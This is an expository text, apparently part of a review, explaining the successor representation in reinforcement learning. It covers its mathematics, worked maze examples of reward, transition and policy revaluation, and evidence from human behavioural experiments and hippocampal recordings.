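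On the first day, the distraction reduced w by 0.12 in the group that faced it (p = 0.01). On the third day, the other group faced it for the first time and showed no significant reduction. This suggests that practice made the difference, though the contrast alone does not prove it. The group that practised with the distraction provides further evidence, as its w rose over the three days by 0.32 on distracted trials, compared with 0.11 on the others.

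Some of that improvement may have come from practice at remembering the digits, since accuracy on them rose from 82% to 90%. The researchers also excluded 16 people whose accuracy was below 70% on any day, so the results describe people who could manage both tasks reasonably well. Feher da Silva and Hare's objection also applies, because w would rise if people corrected mistaken ideas about the game as they played, even if planning had become no easier.

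Economides and colleagues discuss several ways practice might have helped. The calculation may have become more efficient, or people may have needed less effort to recognise the pictures and remember recent results. They might also have done the planning at the end of each trial and stored the answer for the next one. They would then have chosen using cached values that planning had kept up to date. People could even have used a simple rule that produces choices much like those of planning, such as giving credit to the other first picture after a rare transition.

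Under these explanations, people would differ in how well they coped if the game changed. Someone who calculates the values afresh could respond at once if told that A and B had swapped destinations, while someone who relies on stored answers or a fixed rule would first have to revise them. Testing practised players on such a change, with the distraction still present, would help show whether the planning itself had become automatic.

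The result is compatible with the studies in which overtraining produces habits, because people were practising a different kind of task. A rat that presses one lever for one food can use the same response every day. In the two-step task, the best choice keeps changing while the routes between pictures stay the same. A fixed response therefore soon stops earning rewards, but knowing the routes remains useful. Economides and colleagues suggest that this difference determines whether practice strengthens habits or planning. The most direct test would be to add a group for whom the best choice stays the same, which their study did not include.

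## How the successor representation stores predictions

A practised planner may rely on stored answers, which can be predictions instead of values. An agent can store a prediction of which states it will visit, keep a separate record of what each state is worth, and combine the two when it chooses. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, showed how an agent could learn such predictions, which researchers call the successor representation. If a food loses its value, the predictions remain correct and the agent only has to change its record of what the food is worth. Choosing is also quick, because the agent has already worked out where each state leads.

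### Counting future visits

The successor representation is a table, usually written M. It has a row for each state the agent might be in now and a column for each state it might visit later. Each entry is the expected number of visits, with later visits counting for less:

M(s, s′) = E[Σ γᵗ × 1(sₜ = s′)], starting from s₀ = s

Here s is the current state, s′ is a possible future state, and sₜ is the agent's state t steps from now. The term 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in s′ at that step and 0 otherwise. Σ sums over all steps from t = 0 onwards, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over possible futures. With γ at 0.5, being in a state now counts as 1, a guaranteed visit on the next step counts as 0.5, and one on the step after that counts as 0.25.

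Someone who knows how the agent moves from one step to the next can calculate the whole table. Let T(s, s′) be the probability that an agent in state s will be in state s′ one step later, given how it usually behaves. Multiplying the table T by itself gives T², the probabilities two steps ahead, and T³ gives them three steps ahead. At step zero the agent is certain to be where it is. The identity matrix I, a table with 1s along the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, expresses this. Discounting each step and adding them up gives:

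M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

Multiplying this series by γT produces the same series without its first term, so γTM = M − I. Rearranging gives (I − γT)M = I, and therefore:

M = (I − γT)⁻¹

The −1 means the matrix inverse, which is the table that gives I when multiplied by I − γT. This inverse equals I + γT + γ²T² + …, which is the matrix version of 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + …. Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two rooms forever, with γ at 0.5. It is in its current room at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so the entry for that room is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …, or about 1.33. The entry for the other room is 0.5 + 0.125 + …, or about 0.67.

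To get values from M, let R be the list of rewards in each state and V the list of values. As in the derivation in *Reward Bases*, writing out the discounted rewards step by step and changing the brackets brings in M:

V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)R = MR

Calculating a single state's value means multiplying the expected visits to each future state by the reward there, then adding up the results. Some researchers, including Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues in *Predictive representations* (2024), start counting at the next state instead of the current one, which changes the numbers but not the reasoning.

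### Learning the table from experience

An agent can also learn M without knowing T. Each time it moves from s to s′, it updates the row for s:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α[1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)]

The dot stands for every column, 1ₛ is a row with a 1 in the column for s and 0s elsewhere, and α is the learning rate. This update is temporal-difference learning with visits in place of rewards. It produces a separate prediction error for each possible future state, whereas value learning produces only one.

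Suppose an agent walks from state 1 to state 3 to state 5, where the trial ends. Let α and γ both be 0.5, and let each state at first predict only itself. On the first run, the entry in row 1 for state 3 rises from 0 to 0.25, and so does the entry in row 3 for state 5. The entry in row 1 for state 5 is still 0. On the second run, row 3 already predicts state 5 when the agent reaches state 3, so the entry in row 1 for state 5 rises to 0.0625. With more runs, it approaches 0.25.

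Because the rule does not involve reward, an agent can learn M while wandering an empty maze. It therefore doesn't need to search a map to show the latent learning that Tolman found in rats. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, demonstrated this in a simulated ten-by-ten grid maze. Their agent first explored at random for 25,000 steps. The researchers then added a reward and placed the agent directly on the rewarded square 20 times, so it never walked there from anywhere else. The agent's values immediately gave the shortest path from the start. Another agent, which had cached values and could look one step ahead, learned nothing about the route from these visits.

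### Two changes in a six-state task

A small task shows which changes the successor representation can handle. An agent starts in state 1 or state 2. State 1 leads to 3 and then 5, and state 2 leads to 4 and then 6. State 5 holds a reward of 8 and state 6 a reward of 4, and the trial ends at either. With γ at 0.5, a fully trained agent has this table:

| Current state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Value |
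|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

State 1 is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2 and state 2 is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the agent prefers to start in state 1.

Now suppose the two rewards swap places, and the agent discovers this by visiting only states 5 and 6. This is a reward revaluation, a change in the rewards but not in the routes between states, so the agent's predictions are still correct. Combining them with the new rewards gives 0.25 × 4 = 1 for state 1 and 0.25 × 8 = 2 for state 2. The agent now prefers state 2, although it has not returned to either starting state.

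In a transition revaluation, the routes change but the states' rewards do not. For example, the rewards return to their original values, but state 3 now leads to state 6 and state 4 leads to state 5. If the agent learns this by starting several trials in states 3 and 4, it corrects the rows for those two states and values them accurately at 2 and 4. But row 1 still predicts state 5 and row 2 still predicts state 6. The agent therefore values the two starting states at 2 and 1, when they are really worth 1 and 2, and chooses the worse one.

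A model-free agent gets both changes wrong until it revisits the starts, and a model-based agent gets both right.

| Situation | Correct values of states 1 and 2 | Model-free | Successor representation | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Rewards swapped | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Later transitions swapped | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |

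The successor agent could correct its mistake by walking the full routes. With α at 0.5, one run from each start would bring both values to 1.5, and a second would bring them to 1.25 and 1.75, putting them in the right order. The agent could also avoid the mistake by looking one step ahead before consulting its table. It would find that state 1 leads to state 3, now worth 2, and calculate 0.5 × 2 = 1. But if the routes were longer and the change happened further along, searching one step ahead would not be enough.

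Russek and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulated maze. After their agent had learned a route to a reward, they blocked the route with a wall and placed the agent beside the wall 40 times. The agent learned that it could not get through from that square, but its values at the starting point still led it along the old route. No learning rates or other settings would have solved the problem.

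Devaluing a food is a reward revaluation, so an agent using the successor representation passes the standard test for goal-directed action. Its table stores the prediction that pressing the lever leads to a pellet, so the value of pressing falls when the pellet loses its value. This is goal-directed control by the definition used for rats, but it requires no search at the moment of choice, so a rat that stops pressing for a devalued food may not be planning by tree search.

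The successor representation alone also can't explain the habits that overtraining sometimes produces. The agent's table still predicts the pellet, however long the agent has practised pressing. Russek and colleagues attribute habits to a separate system of cached values.

### Old choices in the map

Practice can make the successor representation rigid in a different way. The transition table T combines how the environment works with how the agent behaves:

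T(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. π(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses that action, and Σ sums over all its actions. M therefore predicts where the agent will go if it keeps choosing as it did during learning. In a simulated maze that Carvalho and colleagues describe, one square on the shortest path to a goal had an entry of 0.16 for an agent that moved at random and 0.66 for one that always took the best path. The second agent's entries for squares off that path were zero.

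Dayan had already seen practice narrow an agent's predictions in *Navigating through Temporal Difference*, which used an earlier version of the idea. His simulated agent explored a grid with a barrier across part of it and learned to predict its future locations, which helped it learn the way to a goal faster. After a little unrewarded exploration, the predictions spread smoothly outwards from the agent's position, except at the barrier and the edges. After 2,000 rewarded rounds of learning, the agent took almost the best route to the goal, and its predictions had shrunk towards that path. Dayan called this "a severe limitation" because the agent had lost most of what it had learned about the grid's layout.

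An invented maze shows how this could lead to a bad choice. One corridor leads to a fork, with ten pellets in the left alley and four in the right. A second corridor leads to a box with six pellets. An agent with γ = 0.9 practises going to the fork and turning left, so it values the fork at 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than the box.

Then the experimenter empties the left alley, puts twenty pellets in the right one, and shows the agent each alley without letting it pass through the fork. The practised agent's table entries for the fork are 0.9 for the left alley and 0 for the right one. The agent therefore values the fork at 0.9 × 0 + 0 × 20 = 0 and goes to the box for six pellets. Going to the fork and turning right would have been worth 0.9 × 20 = 18.

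An agent that had explored the maze at random, turning left and right equally often, would do better. Its entries for the two alleys would both be 0.45, so it would value the fork at 0.45 × 20 = 9. It would go there, compare the alleys directly and turn right. In this case, extra practice has made the agent less flexible, even though it knows what each alley contains.

This kind of inflexibility differs from a habit that ignores the outcome. The practised agent responds at once when the left alley loses its food, but it can't work out that a different turn would now be better. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* quotes Ida Momennejad and colleagues, who call such failures a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

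A map biased by past choices can also be useful. In *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026), simulated agents explored for 50 unrewarded trials before a reward was added. Agents whose exploration trials had ended at the future reward site learned the task faster than those that had explored more generally or had been directed to the wrong place. Their maps already gave more weight to the routes they would need. So whether practice helps or harms such an agent depends on how much the new task resembles the old one.

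An agent may learn a successor representation from choices made by others. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that learn by copying recorded behaviour. If the recordings come from several policies, some learning methods produce a mixture of those policies' successor representations.

### Recomputing and replaying

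Russek and colleagues proposed two ways to make the successor representation more flexible.

In the first, the agent stores one-step transitions and its usual choices, and uses them to recalculate M whenever it decides. In the six-state task, learning that state 3 now leads to state 6 would change one row of T. Recalculating (I − γT)⁻¹ would then also correct the predictions for state 1, without the agent revisiting it. This agent solved the simulated maze with the wall.

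However, recalculating M takes time at the moment of choice. Tsurumi and Morita (2025), in *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods*, used a network that stores one-step transitions in its connections and adds up their consequences by repeatedly updating its activity. With their usual discount factor of 0.8 and their stopping rule, the network needs about 42 updates to produce one row of M, whereas an agent that has stored the row can look it up.

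The recalculated table still depends on past choices. Russek and colleagues showed this by training an agent to reach one reward from two starting points, then adding a reward twice as large elsewhere. They placed the agent on the new reward 20 times. When it started from the original position, its values still led it to the smaller reward, because its old policy never took it near the larger one. This is a policy revaluation, a change that requires the agent to make different choices. In the invented maze with the fork, recalculating M would not help either, because the agent would still assume that it turns left.

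An agent could avoid this problem by calculating M for the best policy instead of its usual one, but to find that policy it has to know where the rewards are. Russek and colleagues assumed that the brain predicts future states in one region and adds information about reward later, in another. If the brain is not organised that way, animals may not have this limitation.

Their second proposal, called SR-Dyna, updates the table by replaying memories between decisions. It adapts Dyna, a method by the computer scientist Richard Sutton in which an agent learns from simulated or remembered experience as well as from new experience. SR-Dyna's table, H, predicts future pairs of states and actions instead of states alone. For each remembered step from state s to state s′ by action a, the agent updates:

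H(sa, ·) ← H(sa, ·) + α[1ₛₐ + γH(s′a*, ·) − H(sa, ·)]

Here sa is the remembered state and action, and 1ₛₐ is a row with a 1 in the column for that pair and 0s elsewhere. The action a* is the one that now looks best in s′, even if the agent chose a different one at the time, so replay can remove old choices from the map. In the maze with the fork, turning right now looks best if the agent has tried it at least once. With α at 0.5, replaying one memory of entering the corridor to the fork raises that action's value from 0 to 8.1. Going to the box has a value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the agent now heads for the fork.

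After 10,000 replayed memories, the simulated agent in Russek and colleagues' experiment found the larger reward. They also compared SR-Dyna with an ordinary Dyna agent, which uses replay to update cached values directly. The two agents differed when they had too little time for replay:

| How the agent updates what it stores | Reward revaluation | Transition revaluation | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
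| Successor representation, direct experience only | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Successor representation, recalculated before each choice | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Successor representation, enough replay | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Successor representation, too little replay | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Cached values, enough replay | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Cached values, too little replay | Fails | Fails | Fails |

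Replay therefore makes it harder to infer how an animal makes decisions from its behaviour. An animal that adjusts to all three changes might be searching a model as it chooses, or it might have updated a stored table while resting. Experimenters could try to distinguish the two possibilities by preventing rest before the test. An animal that relies on SR-Dyna should then still adjust to a change in reward but have trouble with a change in routes.

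### Successor features

A table with a row and a column for every state becomes impractical in a large environment. An agent can instead predict features that many states share, such as food, water or danger. Carvalho and colleagues trace these predictions, called successor features, to work by André Barreto and others in 2017. If φ(s) is the list of features in state s, and w lists how much the agent currently values each one, then:

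ψ(s) = E[Σ γᵗ × φ(sₜ)], starting from s₀ = s

V(s) = ψ(s) · w

ψ(s) is the discounted amount of each feature that the agent expects to encounter. The dot means multiplying each amount by its weight and adding up the results.

Suppose that in the six-state task, state 5 contains two pellets and one sip of water, while state 6 contains four sips. Each is two steps from its starting state, so state 1 predicts 0.5 pellets and 0.25 sips, and state 2 predicts one sip. A hungry animal might value a pellet at 4 and a sip at 1, which makes state 1 worth 2.25 and state 2 worth 1. If it becomes thirsty and instead values a pellet at 1 and a sip at 4, state 1 is worth 1.5 and state 2 is worth 4. The animal can change its preference without learning anything new about the routes.

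Successor features depend on the policy too, but an agent can store a separate set for each of several policies. When its goal changes, it calculates how much reward it would get under each policy and chooses the action with the highest value. Carvalho and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement. If the new weights are a combination of those the agent trained on, and its predictions are accurate, the agent will do at least as well as it would by following its best stored policy. In the maze with the fork, an agent with separate predictions for turning left and turning right would value the fork at 0 under the first policy and 18 under the second, and would go to the fork.

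### Whether it lies between habit and planning

Researchers often describe the successor representation as lying between model-free and model-based control, and *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations* states that this was the idea's original purpose. Dayan's 1993 abstract gives a different purpose, to help an agent generalise between states that lead to similar futures. If two corridors lead to the same room, for instance, what an agent learns about one should help it judge the other. *The Successor Representation and Temporal Context*, by Gershman, Moore and colleagues, describes the original aim as Dayan does.

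The description does fit a successor agent's flexibility, because without recalculation or replay the agent adjusts immediately to only one of the two changes in the six-state task. It also fits the amount of computation needed to make a choice. A model-free agent looks up one number, a successor agent multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and a model-based agent may have to follow many branching paths.

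The successor representation saves time when choosing by storing far more than a model-free agent or a one-step model does. In a grid of 100 squares, a model-free agent stores 100 state values, while M has 10,000 entries. A one-step model of the same grid needs at most 400 entries for the routes, because an agent can make no more than four moves from each square.

The way an agent learns the successor representation also makes it hard to place neatly between model-free and model-based methods. Lehnert and Littman (2020), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent learns successor features by a form of temporal-difference learning, as a model-free agent learns values. But these features let it predict future rewards, as a model-based agent does. Janner (2021), in *The successor representation, gamma-models, and infinite-horizon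 prediction*, argues that the distinction between model-free and model-based methods is less clear than it first appears. It may be more useful to ask what an agent predicts, and whether it does so during training or when it has to choose.

The successor representation falls between two methods in flexibility, but that also does not make it a stage that training passes through on the way to search. More experience under the same policy makes M a more accurate prediction of where that policy will lead, but does not give the agent a procedure for comparing routes it has never taken. Recalculation requires a separate model of one-step transitions, and replay requires a memory of individual steps.

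An agent with a perfect table M could in principle recover a model of one-step transitions, since rearranging the formula for M gives T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. But these transitions would be averages over the agent's past choices and would not show what each action does. The agent would also need a way to calculate T and then search it, and the learning rule for M doesn't provide either.

Training could equally move an agent in the other direction, away from search. An agent that begins with a one-step model and searches it for every decision could calculate M once and store it. Its decisions would become faster, but it would stop adjusting to some changes in the routes.

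## Evidence that people and animals use successor representations

A successor representation adjusts better to changed rewards than to changed routes, whereas neither model-free nor model-based control shows this difference. Experimenters can look for it in people's choices. Neuroscientists have also found activity resembling M, the table of predictions, in and around the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory and navigation.

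### Changed rewards and changed routes

In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues published two experiments that tested for this difference. In the first, 58 people played twenty short games. Each game had six pictures in two sequences of three, and each sequence ended in a reward. People watched the pictures without choosing where to go, and sorted each one as a face, a scene or an object, which showed whether they were paying attention.

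During the learning phase, people saw both sequences in full. After every five pictures, they said which of the two middle pictures they preferred, and the phase ended once they had picked the better one three times or had seen twenty pictures. They then rated which starting picture led to more reward. In the relearning phase, every sequence began at a middle picture. In eight of the games, the final rewards were swapped (reward revaluation). In another eight, each middle picture now led to the other sequence's final picture (transition revaluation). In the remaining four, nothing changed. In the test phase, people rated the two starting pictures again.

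Both changes reverse which starting picture is better. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers traditionally treated adjustment to either change as a sign of model-based learning, because people never see the starting pictures during relearning.

Momennejad and colleagues measured how far each person's preference shifted towards the newly better starting point. Preferences shifted more after reward revaluation than after transition revaluation (p < 0.01). Both shifts were larger than those in the control games, where nothing had changed, so forgetting cannot explain them. People also answered most slowly after transition revaluation and most quickly in the control games.

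A pure model-free learner would not have adjusted to either change, because it had no new experience of the starting pictures. A pure model-based learner that had noticed both changes would have adjusted equally well to each. A mixture of the two doesn't explain the results either, because it would have adjusted partly, but to the same degree in both cases. People using only a successor representation would have ignored the new routes completely, but the participants adjusted to them somewhat.

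The researchers therefore combined model-based values with values from a successor representation:

preference = b × [w × model-based value + (1 − w) × successor value]

Here b converts values into ratings and w is the weight on model-based control. If full adjustment counts as 1, the predicted score is b after reward revaluation and b × w after transition revaluation. For example, hypothetical scores of 0.5 and 0.4 would give b = 0.5 and w = 0.8.

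This mixture fitted the average scores better than either method alone, but a better fit was almost certain because the mixture has two adjustable numbers and only two scores to fit. The control games don't help to separate the models, since all of them predict no change there. Stronger evidence for the mixture is that neither method alone can adjust partially to changed routes and better to changed rewards.

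The model-based part of the mixture could represent either a search at the moment of choice or replay that updates the stored predictions beforehand, as in SR-Dyna, the method Russek and colleagues proposed. The slow answers after a route change fit a search better, because replay would have updated the predictions before the question appeared. But people may also have hesitated because they were less sure of the answer.

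### A new reward where nobody had been going

People could also produce these results if they were fully model-based but learned about routes more slowly than about rewards. Momennejad and colleagues designed their second experiment partly to test this. They recruited 115 people online and excluded 27 who had not learned the best choices, which left 88.

People steered a character through the rooms of a castle. The first room led to two others, and each of those led to two of three reward rooms. After 39 practice trials, people had nine relearning trials that never began in the first room, and then made a single test choice in that room. Besides reward and transition revaluation, the experiment included policy revaluation, in which a new reward appears somewhere that people's old choices would not have taken them.

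A model-based learner should switch to the newly best path, even if it learns routes slowly, because the routes have not changed. Someone relying on a successor representation should miss the new reward, as the practised agent did in the maze with the fork.

The odds that people changed their first choice were about 2.2 times as high after reward revaluation as after transition revaluation, and 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. The transition and policy conditions did not differ significantly (p = 0.58). The lower odds after policy revaluation than after reward revaluation are good evidence against slow learning of routes, which predicts that the two would be equally easy. But the odds of switching after transition revaluation were still about ten times those in the control game, so the successor representation was at most part of how people chose.

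### A larger study with a different result

Nine years later, a bigger study found that people handled policy revaluation very well. In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) tested whether heavy drinkers depend more on successor representations. The 520 people they analysed, half of them high-risk drinkers, played online in either a virtual bar, where they collected drinks, or a virtual apartment, where they collected cash.

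The game had ten states and four possible paths. People first made 24 learning trips from the starting state. They had no choice of path on the first four, which covered each path once. They then made nine relearning trips that began partway along. Finally, they made five test trips from the starting state without finding out what they had earned.

The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment adjusted far better to new rewards than to new routes. After a route change, they were no more likely to switch paths than in the control condition. But they did as well after policy revaluation as after reward revaluation (p = 0.19 for the difference). An ordinary successor representation can't explain their success after policy revaluation, because they had chosen the path that later became best on only about 1% of learning trips, so the representation should have given it almost no weight.

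One possible explanation is a model-based learner that updates routes slowly, which the 2017 experiment had seemed to rule out. Suppose that each time such a learner sees a new route, it moves its estimate of where a state leads a tenth of the way toward the new route. After three trips, it gives the new route a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27, and still plans as if the old route were more likely. The probability would pass one half after seven trips. The learner could adjust to new rewards without this delay if it learned about them faster.

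Musial and colleagues prefer another explanation, that people may have stored the predictions of an agent that chooses at random, like the earlier agent that explored both alleys of a maze equally often. These predictions give some weight to every path, so people can take a new reward into account wherever it appears. But the predictions are still based on the old routes, so they fail when those routes change.

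The explanations make the following predictions. The last column concerns extra relearning trips that begin partway along, as in the experiment.

| Explanation or result | New reward where old choices led | New reward where they did not | New routes | Extra relearning of new routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor representation from a person's own choices | Adjusts | Fails | Fails | No help |
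| Successor representation from random choices | Adjusts | Adjusts | Fails | No help |
| Model-based control with slow learning of routes | Adjusts | Adjusts | Fails at first | Helps |
| Momennejad and colleagues' castle game | Adjusted most | Adjusted less | Adjusted less | Not tested |
| Musial and colleagues' apartment game, low-risk drinkers | Adjusted | Adjusted | No clear adjustment | Not tested |

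The existing data do not clearly distinguish the random-choice explanation from the slow-learning one. Musial and colleagues compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra adjustable numbers and gives better models lower scores. A version of the random-choice model whose map kept only predictions about likely goals scored 141 on average, against 148 for the slow learner. Both models improved when the researchers added some model-free control. The difference is small, and the random-choice model needed an assumption that the researchers added after seeing the results, that people formed their map on the first four trips and then left it alone until relearning.

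Across all 520 people, test choices took about 552 milliseconds after a route change, 599 after reward revaluation and 616 after policy revaluation. Musial and colleagues argue that someone searching a model would not be quickest when the routes had changed. But a slow learner who had barely registered the new routes would have little to reconsider, so a fast response does not show that the person was using stored predictions. In the 2017 experiment, people were slowest after a route change.

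Musial and colleagues propose giving people more relearning trips. A slow model-based learner would eventually adjust to the new routes, while one relying on a stored map would not. The test would be more convincing if it also limited people's chances to replay what they had learned, since replay could update a stored map too.

People may have handled policy revaluation much better than in 2017 because the forced trips at the start gave everyone some experience of every path. In the bar, both high-risk and low-risk drinkers showed a smaller gap between how well they handled new rewards and new routes, and their choices were consistent with greater reliance on model-free values. High-risk drinkers did not depend more on successor representations than low-risk drinkers did in either setting.

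### Updating predictions from trial to trial

If people formed a map of the whole game from four trips, they must have learned faster than the basic update rule allows. Under that rule, a single trip can't update the starting state's prediction of where the path ends. An eligibility trace, which is a fading record of recently visited states, solves this by letting each new arrival update the predictions of all those states at once. The parameter λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the update reaches earlier states. In the six-state task described earlier, one run from state 1 through state 3 to state 5 left state 1's prediction of state 5 at 0. With λ at 0.75, that run would have raised it to about 0.09.

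Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, looked for such traces in the speed of people's keypresses. They reanalysed an experiment in which people pressed a particular key or pair of keys in response to each of 1,500 cues. Unknown to the participants, the order of the cues followed a random walk through a network of 15 points. The researchers had data from 173 to 185 people for each of three kinds of network.

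In one network with three tightly connected clusters, people responded more slowly when the walk crossed into a new cluster, although each crossing was as likely as any other single step. A successor representation can explain this slowing, unlike a record of one-step probabilities, because the walk usually stays within a cluster for several steps, which makes the cues inside it more expected. People were also faster on the second cue in a new cluster than on the first (p = 0.02), as the successor representation predicts.

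The best single predictor of speed was a much simpler model, which predicted cues from how often they had appeared recently, regardless of the cue just shown. It fitted better than the successor representation on all three networks. Adding a successor representation to it improved the fit further, and by more than adding one-step probabilities did. The estimates of λ ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, so most of the learning appears to come from eligibility traces.

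Kahn and colleagues also tested for traces without relying on these models. If cue S appears, then another cue, then cue T, someone with a trace begins to associate S with T even though T did not immediately follow S. When S next appeared and T followed directly, people responded about 30 milliseconds faster than in matched sequences without the first S (p = 0.003). A similar test for one-step updating found a difference of only 3.5 milliseconds (p = 0.87). But that test used about 15,500 sequences, compared with 94,000 in the test for traces, and could have missed an effect as large as 30 milliseconds.

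These results show that people learn predictions reaching several steps ahead, but the task involved no choices and didn't reward long-range prediction. People only had to press the keys for the cue on the screen. Kahn and colleagues suggest teaching people a network in this way and then asking them to plan routes through it for reward, which would show whether the same predictions guide decisions.

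Eligibility traces also do not make transition revaluation easy, because they update predictions only for recently visited states. Relearning begins partway along a path, so the starting state has not been visited recently and its predictions stay out of date.

### Why the way rats explore matters

Tolman's latent-learning experiments showed that unrewarded exploration helps rats once food appears. Later experiments found that how the rats explore affects how much it helps. Menezes and colleagues simulated unrewarded exploration to explain this difference.

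In an experiment by Karn and Munn, some rats explored a maze for five days, and each trial ended when they reached the empty spot where food would later be. Other rats explored for as long, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they were. The rats whose trials had ended at the future food site later learned fastest, followed by the other rats that had explored, and then by rats that had not.

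Sutherland and Linggard found a related effect in rats that had to swim to a hidden platform. Rats that had earlier experienced the platform in its correct place found it quickly. Those that had experienced it in the wrong place were at first slower than rats with no earlier experience, but overtook them after learning the correct place.

A successor representation can explain these differences because it stores where the animal usually ended up. Menezes and colleagues also tested a Dyna agent, which uses replay to improve cached values. Its later learning did not depend on how it had explored, so they conclude that the differences arise because the successor representation stores past behaviour.

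The simulations are less decisive than this comparison suggests. When exploration ended at a fixed place, the researchers made the agent replay staying there, to represent the time rats spend confined in a goal box. They did not do this for agents with general exploration, so the extra replay may account for some of the difference. Real rats might also find leaving the maze rewarding, and ordinary cached values could then draw them back to where the experimenter had picked them up.

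One-way doors offer a better test. Simulated successor agents that explored a maze with these doors later mastered it without them, within a strict step limit. Agents that had explored without doors did not, and the Dyna agents gained no advantage from exploring with doors. An earlier experiment by Daub used doors only after the rats had explored, so it did not test this prediction.

### Predictive maps in the hippocampus

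The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. In 2017, Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed that these cells represent where the animal is likely to go, as well as where it is. On this view, the cell for a given place fires according to how strongly the animal's current location predicts that place. Its activity across the maze would match one column of M.

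Suppose a rat always walks in the same direction along a corridor, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The place cell for one spot should fire at full strength when the rat is there, at half strength one step earlier and at a quarter two steps earlier. It should be silent one step later, because the rat never turns back. A cell that represented location alone would fire equally on both sides of the spot. The proposal could explain evidence that place cells anticipate upcoming locations and that rewards and the animal's usual movements affect their firing. Stachenfeld and colleagues also argued that grid cells, neurons in a neighbouring region, hold a compressed form of the same map, which could reduce noise in the predictions.

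*Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* (Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues, 2026) applied successor representations to the subiculum, the main output region of the hippocampus. Some cells there fire along walls and others in corners. In an older theory, each wall cell has a preferred distance and direction from a boundary. Bennett and colleagues instead simulated place cells, moved a virtual animal along paths recorded from real rodents, and let it learn which place cells would become active next.

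Rodents spend most of their time near walls. In one recording, the animal spent 86% of its time in the outer half of a square box's floor area. The model's predictions therefore stretched along the walls and into the corners. About 36% of its simulated cells met the criterion for a wall cell, compared with 41% of 1,285 recorded cells. In both the model and the recordings, the wall cells' preferred distances clustered close to the walls, and their preferred directions clustered at right angles to them. The standard version of the older theory spreads preferred distances and directions evenly, so it does not predict this clustering.

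That comparison depends partly on how researchers set up the older theory. A version with more cells tuned to short distances would fit better, but it would need another explanation for the uneven tuning, which the successor model derives from the animals' movements. Bennett and colleagues also found that the subiculum's predictions extend further into the future than those of CA1, the part of the hippocampus that supplies much of its input.

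An animal may have neurons whose firing resembles M without using M to choose. A planner that searches one step at a time could use the same activity to recognise places or estimate distances. The activity could also support memory without affecting which way the animal turns. Bennett and colleagues modelled how animals moved around square boxes, not how they chose between rewards. The evidence would be more convincing if, after a change of route, researchers could forecast a rat's next wrong turn from outdated predictions in its hippocampus or subiculum.

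### Joining two familiar routes

*The Hippocampus Rapidly Integrates Sequence Representations During Novel Multistep Predictions* (Tarder-Stoll, Baldassano and Aly, 2025) reports signs that the brain can quickly work a new link into everything it already knows about a route. If it can, people should not have to repeat the whole journey before adjusting to the change.

Thirty-two participants first learned four sequences of eight virtual environments. They then watched short videos of two new links, which joined two of the sequences into a single loop of sixteen. In a brain scanner, they saw one environment and judged which of two others would come sooner. To answer some questions, they had to follow a new link, although they had never travelled the whole loop.

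Soon after people learned the links, activity patterns in the hippocampus became more alike across the joined sequence than across the sequences that had stayed separate. The size of this effect predicted how well people updated their judgements. This comes closer to showing that people use a hippocampal map than a resemblance between neural activity and the successor matrix M does. But it is still a correlation, and people were judging the order of events rather than choosing between rewards.

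If people adjust to new routes through rapid integration, this counts against a successor representation that changes only through direct experience, but not against one that uses replay or recalculates its table.

It also predicts that people should do well at transition revaluation, yet Momennejad's participants adjusted only partly and Musial's low-risk drinkers in the apartment showed no clear adjustment. Instructions may explain the difference. Tarder-Stoll and colleagues told people that the sequences had joined and asked them to add the new links to stories they had made up to remember the order, whereas participants in the revaluation experiments had to work out the consequences themselves. Neither revaluation experiment recorded brain activity, so we can't tell whether people who failed to adjust had also failed to integrate the new routes. Repeating the 2026 game in a scanner, with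 and without an instruction to connect the new routes to the start, would help to answer this.

### Changes with practice

Momennejad's participants became better at adjusting over the twenty games of the first experiment, but their improvement did not differ detectably between changed rewards and changed routes (p = 0.70). Every game used new sequences, so people were practising how to respond to changes in general. We can therefore infer little from this result about long training in one unchanging environment.

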